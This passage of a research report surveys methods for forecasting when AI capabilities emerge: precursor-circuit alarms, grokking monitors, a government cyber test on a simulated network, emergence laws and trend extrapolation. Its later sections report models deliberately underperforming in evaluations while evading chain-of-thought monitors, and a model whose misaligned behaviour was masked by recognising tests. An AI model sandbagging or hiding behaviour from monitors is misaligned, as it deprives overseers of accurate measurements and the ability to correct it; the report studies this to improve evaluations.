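The remedy was to raise an alarm only when a second signal, an early, gradual improvement in copying, appeared at the same evaluation as the first. This behavioural signal was also unreliable on its own, appearing too early in two of the ten runs that acquired the capability. Requiring both signals produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten successful runs, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the capability appeared, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

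In the first language, the gradual improvement in behaviour did not predict when the jump would come (rank correlation −0.03), and Howe concluded that the timing of the transition can be predicted from circuits but not from early behaviour. The second language complicates this case for internal signals, because the circuit formed whether or not the capability later appeared, and the behavioural signal was needed to forecast it.

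Howe calls the combined alarm certified because it produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across both languages. That is a strong word for this amount of evidence. At the 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9% overall and 26% in the harder language, which had ten of the runs.

### A delay that grows with the run

The forecast of roughly 975 steps after the alarm had stayed accurate under two changes of settings, and Howe wanted to know why. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed forecast had worked only because those first two changes happened to leave the pace of learning about the same.

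The delay was much more stable as a proportion of the run. In 80 runs with both languages and various settings, the alarm sounded at a median of 84.3% of the time the capability took to arrive, and always between 73.9% and 89.8%. (For the harder language, this refers to the combined alarm.) The revised rule is therefore:

earliest arrival = 1.11 × step of the alarm

most likely arrival = 1.19 × step of the alarm

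latest arrival = 1.36 × step of the alarm

If the alarm sounds at step 10,000, the capability should appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600, most likely near step 11,900. Howe found this pattern after seeing the 80 runs, so the third blind test is the only independent test of it. In that test, the capability appeared at 1.16 to 1.23 times the step of the alarm.

The revised rule is more general but less precise. In the original set of runs, an alarm at step 5,500 would give a range from about 6,100 to 7,500. That 1,400-step range is not much narrower than the 1,750-step spread of all 30 arrivals. The rule is most useful for a new configuration with no earlier runs for comparison. Howe has no explanation for why the alarm comes about five sixths of the way to the capability, but suggests that different skills may be competing for the same training signal.

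### Monitors that fail when the recipe changes

Howe developed the scoring rules on 466 grokking runs, where the results were much less encouraging. The runs included transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, interventions moved grokking earlier or later by a factor of up to about 100.

A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before grokking, on held-out runs of the kind it had been trained on. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure, partly because it checked the overall size of the weights. But some networks still grokked when interventions held their weights at sizes at which ordinary runs never generalise. These interventions made the signals that had kept false alarms down unreliable. When Howe trained the forecaster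 only on ordinary runs and tested it on the altered ones, it gave almost no useful warning.

A simpler monitor, which used only the contents of the network's representations, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning after the training recipe changed, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that resembled successful ones. Howe got the best compromise by combining it with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier work on why these networks grok, rather than fitted to the runs. The combined monitor gave 12,400 steps of warning under the new recipe and missed nothing. Knowing the mechanism helped by indicating which part of the monitor would stay valid.

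In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms under the 5% limit. Some blocked networks had built all the structure they needed but still couldn't generalise, and they showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for images, and vice versa.

Another monitor needed no labelled examples and had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, which would have been the most impressive lead time in the study. But in a follow-up test that Howe had specified in advance, it raised false alarms on new blocked runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions in the runs rather than signs that grokking was coming.

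### From small runs to large models

Howe's successful forecasts cover one capability, copying repeated text, in two-layer models and artificial languages. Howe is the study's only author and ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before collecting the data, but no outside body held them.

Some evidence suggests that the order of events is the same in larger models. Howe examined seven public sets of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, mostly from models with up to about a billion parameters, and the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability in all three families. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and copying was absent. But the next checkpoint Howe examined was at 21 billion tokens, and copying had already appeared by then, so we can't tell from these data whether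 the forecast of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm would have been right. Public families also usually contain only one run for each configuration, which rules out the comparison between seeds.

A capability can also weaken after it appears. The smallest Pythia model had an induction score of 0.93 soon after the jump but only 0.36 after 67 billion tokens. Someone who stopped monitoring once the forecast came true would have missed the decline.

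The method's most serious limit is that it needs a known precursor. Researchers understood the induction circuit in detail before Howe built an alarm for it, but for most capabilities nobody knows which internal structure forms first. The method also needs many runs to measure the usual delay, and blocked runs to measure false alarms. Howe suggests that developers could make blocked runs at any scale by removing the training data that a capability depends on. A developer with a single very large run would have to do this with smaller models and assume that the same proportion holds in the large one, an assumption nobody has tested.

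## Forecasting dangerous capabilities across scale and training changes

Copying repeated text is harmless, and researchers understood its mechanism long before Howe tried to forecast it. Developers and governments mostly want warning of other capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. To forecast one of these from a model's internals, a forecaster needs five things:

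1. a named capability, with a test that settles whether it has arrived
2. a known precursor inside the network
3. evidence that the precursor forms first, early enough to leave time to act
4. a relation between precursor and capability that holds in larger models and under changed training recipes
5. a known false-alarm rate, measured on models that never acquire the capability

Howe had at least some evidence for each of these in two-layer transformers. A recent jump in cyber capability illustrates how much harder such evidence is to obtain for the largest models.

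### A jump on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The testers had planted a weak route for models to find in the institute's earlier networks, but they planted none in Zero Energy. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

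| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The error makes the two successes less impressive, but if it applied equally to all three models, it can't explain why one of them failed.

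Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because, as the institute notes, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Like an exact-match score, this result may also exaggerate how much the underlying skills improved. If one failed step out of 50 ruined an attempt, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 0.5% of runs, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time in 78%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so this is only a rough picture, but other tests of the same two generations do look more gradual. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports these success rates:

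| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The older model already had a good deal of the ability, and the newer one still fails at the hardest level.

These numbers measure the capability gap from the models' outputs. The institute also observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, behavior it had not seen before on its simulated networks. This describes how the models succeeded, but many internal differences could produce the same behavior, including wider knowledge, better recovery from errors or a greater tendency to keep trying.

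Attributing the gap to differences in the models' internals would require intervening on the models, and only OpenAI or someone it gives access to could do this, because the weights are private. Zero Energy would be a poor benchmark for measuring how much of the gap an intervention recovers. GPT-5.6 Sol might gain half of what it lacked and still have no successes, so the measured recovery would be zero. The attack scenarios would work better because they can show partial recovery. Raising the older model from 27% to 43% on them would recover half of the gap.

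### What exactly is supposed to arrive?

Howe could define the arrival of copying with a single numerical threshold, but definitions of dangerous capabilities are much looser. OpenAI assigns risk levels under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding which capabilities need which safeguards. The highest level is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, all without a human directing each step.

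This is a sensible definition for deciding on safeguards, but it combines several skills and leaves "many" and "well-protected" to judgement. Two careful evaluators could disagree by months about when a model first met it. Even the difficulty of individual tasks is uncertain. In Irregular's results, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for that model.

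A forecaster could split the capability into narrower ones and set a warning for each. Irregular, for example, tests short tasks in separate domains as well as complete attacks that require planning and recovery from failures. But if a complete attack needs all of these skills, a model can carry it out only once the last of them is good enough, and the forecaster has to predict which skill that will be.

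Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions on the relevant biology. Even an alarm that predicted the exam score perfectly would not show how much the model could help a person in a laboratory.

### Precursors with other uses

Several mechanisms described earlier probably contribute to cyber capability. Retrieval heads help a model find a detail in a long text, and function-vector heads help it pick up a task from examples. But these heads also form in language models that are useless at attacking networks, so an alarm based on them would go off in nearly every training run.

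Skills more closely related to the capability have the same problem. A mechanism that detects errors in a program is as useful for repairing software as for attacking it, so training on large amounts of code tends to favor it in any model. Predicting cyber capability is likely to resemble the case of Howe's harder artificial language, where previous-token heads had another use and triggered the alarm even in runs that could not learn to copy.

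The best precursor would therefore be the necessary part that forms last, which may not be the most fundamental. Previous-token heads worked well for copying because they formed about five sixths of the way to the capability. Induction heads form within the first few billion tokens of training, so even if every cyberattack depended on them, finding them would barely help predict when a model could carry one out.

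Researchers know more about the mechanism behind biological knowledge. When Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, a circuit for recalling facts formed before the models knew facts about individuals. The same circuit presumably serves all kinds of facts, so its presence can't indicate whether a model will learn about dangerous pathogens. That depends mainly on what the training text contains and how often, which a developer can check without examining the model's internals.

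Post-training makes the timing even less certain. Reinforcement learning seems to rely largely on mechanisms that the base model already has, so a precursor might be complete at the end of pretraining while the capability appears only after the developer trains the model to use it. The delay would then depend on the developer's schedule. A forecast would therefore have to be conditional, such as "the capability will appear if the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning on long programming tasks."

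### Changed recipes and unlucky runs

Developers usually change how they train models from one generation to the next. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. A relation between a precursor and a capability measured on the GPT-5.6 generation could be used to forecast that capability in GPT-6 Astra only if it held despite those changes and any others that OpenAI did not describe.

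Howe's fixed forecast failed when only the learning rate or the batch size changed. The proportional rule that replaced it has not been tested on a change from two layers to a hundred, or from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Chance differences between training runs are another source of error. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) trained nine additional versions of each of five small Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters), changing only the random seed, which gave 50 runs including the originals. Training mostly followed a very similar course across seeds and sizes, which gives some support for generalising from small runs. But a few runs were outliers, and a developer who trains one very large model can't tell beforehand whether it will be an outlier.

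The stability may also depend on the skill, since the small addition models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* fell into separate clusters depending on the seed. If a dangerous capability varies with the seed in the same way, the right forecast for a given model size is a probability, and estimating it would take many training runs at that size.

### Filtered models as control runs

A forecaster needs blocked runs to measure false alarms. Some developers and researchers already filter training data for safety reasons, and their models seem to provide such runs.

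Biological knowledge is the best case. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. This resistance matters because a model that acquired the capability after slight retraining would be a poor control.

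The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. They are therefore suitable controls for an alarm meant to predict what dangerous information a model has learned, but not for one meant to predict what it can do with a search engine. An alarm that went off in a filtered model might be correctly detecting the ability to use information the model is given.

Models trained on filtered data have one major advantage over Howe's simpler controls. Filtering leaves ordinary biology in the training data, so the general machinery for recalling and combining biological facts should still form. This creates a case where a precursor develops for other reasons but the capability doesn't follow. Such a case is hard to arrange on purpose, and Howe needed three attempts to design a language that produced one. In one failed version, the models could not learn the language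 at all, so nothing in training favored the precursor. In another, the language was so rich that the models did not learn to copy within the training budget, even when copying was possible.

Cyber capability is probably much harder to filter out, because it draws heavily on general programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for its customers. Suppose that removing cyberattack material from the training data lowers a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and that the previous model scored 30%. The filter then undoes only a sixth of the improvement:

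(90 − 80) / (90 − 30) = 0.17

A model that scores 80% has the capability by any reasonable threshold. An alarm during its training would be correct, so counting the run as a control would understate the alarm's accuracy. To get a real control, a developer might have to remove so much that the resulting model no longer resembled the one it was supposed to stand in for.

The number of controls is a further obstacle. Howe requires at least five blocked runs for setting the thresholds and another five for testing them. Those minimums still leave a wide margin of error. If an alarm stays silent in n blocked runs, the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that result, at the 95% confidence level, is:

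1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 blocked runs with no false alarms. That is feasible with two-layer transformers, expensive with 6.9-billion-parameter models and infeasible with the largest models.

If a developer trains two models with the same recipe but filters the data for only one, they differ in far fewer ways than two generations of a commercial model. Researchers could compare their checkpoints to look for structures that form only in the unfiltered model. They could then test any they find as candidate precursors on other runs.

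### Forecasting from fine-tuned small models

Other forecasters avoid the search for a precursor altogether. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from models that perform no better than chance on a task and try to predict how much better a model has to be before it succeeds from a few examples in its prompt. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the point of emergence further. The forecast reverses this shift:

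1. Collect checkpoints that still perform at chance level, and record the pretraining loss of each. A lower loss means a better model.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint on the task several times, with different amounts of data.
3. Fit a curve that is flat up to the point of emergence and then rises in a straight line:

   performance = A × max(E − pretraining loss, 0) + B

   Here B is the starting level, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the ability emerges.
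4. Let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

   E = k × (log D)^α + C

To fit the emergence law, Snell and colleagues estimate k, α and C together with A and B, giving more weight to the runs with little fine-tuning data. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives E, the predicted point of emergence without fine-tuning.

Under the law, with invented values of k = 0.03, α = 1 and C = 1.75, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples would acquire the ability at a pretraining loss of 1.96. Without fine-tuning, the ability should appear with a five-example prompt once pretraining loss falls to 1.80.

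One training run can supply all the checkpoints, because models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed similarly, even after fine-tuning. The method therefore needs fairly little computation. Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with three billion parameters and tested it on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The predicted points were within 0.1 nats of the true ones and often much closer. In some cases, the forecast worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the ones used to make it.

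Those distances are modest. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation, far more than a factor of four. If loss falls by 17% for each tenfold increase in size, as it does in the Pythia models, an error of 0.1 nats at a loss of 2 corresponds to almost a doubling in size. Snell and colleagues also chose benchmarks on which larger open models had already succeeded. They withheld those models from the fit, which makes the test fair, but they knew that the ability would emerge, and a forecaster of dangerous capabilities doesn't.

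The method would suit multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, since they have the same form as MMLU. Long cyberattacks are unsuitable because the law requires small models that score above chance after fine-tuning, and even after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, a small model would probably never complete a task that takes GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours. Programming problems are a more realistic target, and Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Applying the method to a dangerous skill also involves training models to have that skill, so the developer would have to keep those models secure.

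A deeper problem is that the law measures progress by pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its base model's pretraining loss. An emergence law fitted to base models would therefore fail to predict any jump from better post-training, which may well explain much of the difference between recent generations of models.

Howe (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecast, which predicts across model sizes, from a precursor alarm, which predicts within a training run. The two could be combined, with an emergence law indicating which planned model is likely to acquire a capability and an alarm then estimating when during its training.

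### Extrapolating from test scores

The AI Security Institute's own forecasts are simpler. It measures the length of a task by the time human experts need, and estimates how long a task AI systems can complete on their own with a given reliability and how quickly that length is growing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks completed with 80% reliability.

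Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the revised projections too. According to Thesis9, the institute raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the Zero Energy result that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

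These forecasts correctly predicted the direction of progress but always underestimated its speed. They also can't anticipate a change of pace, because they contain no information about what causes progress. The AI Security Institute found that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the leading models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but warned that this does not predict whether they will match the most recent jumps in capability.

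| Forecaster | What it requires | Best result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor alarm | A known circuit and blocked runs | 24 of 25 arrivals within the predicted range in Howe's blind tests | Tested on one harmless capability in tiny models |
| Emergence law | Checkpoints and fine-tuning data for the task | Within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks | Does not reflect gains from post-training |
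| Trend in test scores | Repeated tests of released models | Correctly predicted rapid growth in cyber capability | Underestimated the pace several times in a row |

Only the trend forecasts cover both the capability and the models of interest. They are still the best available for planning, provided that users treat the published doubling time as a cautious estimate. A precursor alarm could improve on them only by warning of a jump that departs from the trend, and nobody has tested an alarm on such a jump in a large model.

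### What developers use internals for

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra defines the Critical rating by what the model can do, and none of its main points cites evidence from activations. The institute's results also support the rating by demonstrating an outcome. Thesis9 describes one of OpenAI's criteria as the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A successful test is better evidence of this ability than any internal structure could be.

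Internals become more relevant when a test might understate what a model can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. OpenAI obtained these results mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

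Anthropic has used internals for a similar purpose when assessing a model's behaviour. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents the case as a template for useful work.

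The same approach could in principle reveal a hidden capability. If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested raised its score on a hacking benchmark, the original score would have been too low. Correcting that score wouldn't forecast the next model's capabilities, but trend forecasts depend on such measurements. These forecasts already underestimate capabilities, and deliberate underperformance would make them even lower.

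### The turn to near-term uses

In its statement, the Google DeepMind team also announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks in favour of problems where it can measure progress soon. It was disappointed with the results of the more ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with large errors, and self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments and write long chains of thought, all of which an attack on Zero Energy involves.

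The team recommends starting with the simplest method and judging it by a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. For Sonnet 4.5, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite years of work on them. The team considers reverse-engineering networks one bet among several and does not say others should stop, but it argues that an additional researcher is now more likely to make a difference elsewhere.

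Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is the number of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, that call for investigating what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also continues basic research on how models generalise, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Predicting alignment, like predicting capability, requires understanding how training changes a network.

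A forum post titled *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the two aims are harder to combine than this suggests. It argues that when researchers judge interpretability by the same scores as methods that ignore internals, work that scores well survives at the expense of work that produces understanding. The post's example is systems that translate activations into text, like the one Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. Such a system may invent thoughts the model never had, and a user can't trace which part of an activation led to the explanation.

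The history of forecasting gives this objection some support. Howe's alarm depends on the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues, among others, worked out that circuit to understand in-context learning, years before anyone used it to predict a training run. A team seeking only results within 18 months might have had little reason to study two-layer attention-only models in such detail.

But the same history also supports the demand for objective tests. Researchers had described precursors and progress measures for years without reporting lead times or false alarms, and one of Howe's monitors looked like the best until it failed a test fixed in advance. The Google DeepMind team says a proxy task can be to make a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about a model and check it. A forecast of when a capability will appear, published before the training run begins, would meet that standard.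 It would also require the detailed understanding of mechanisms that the forum post defends.
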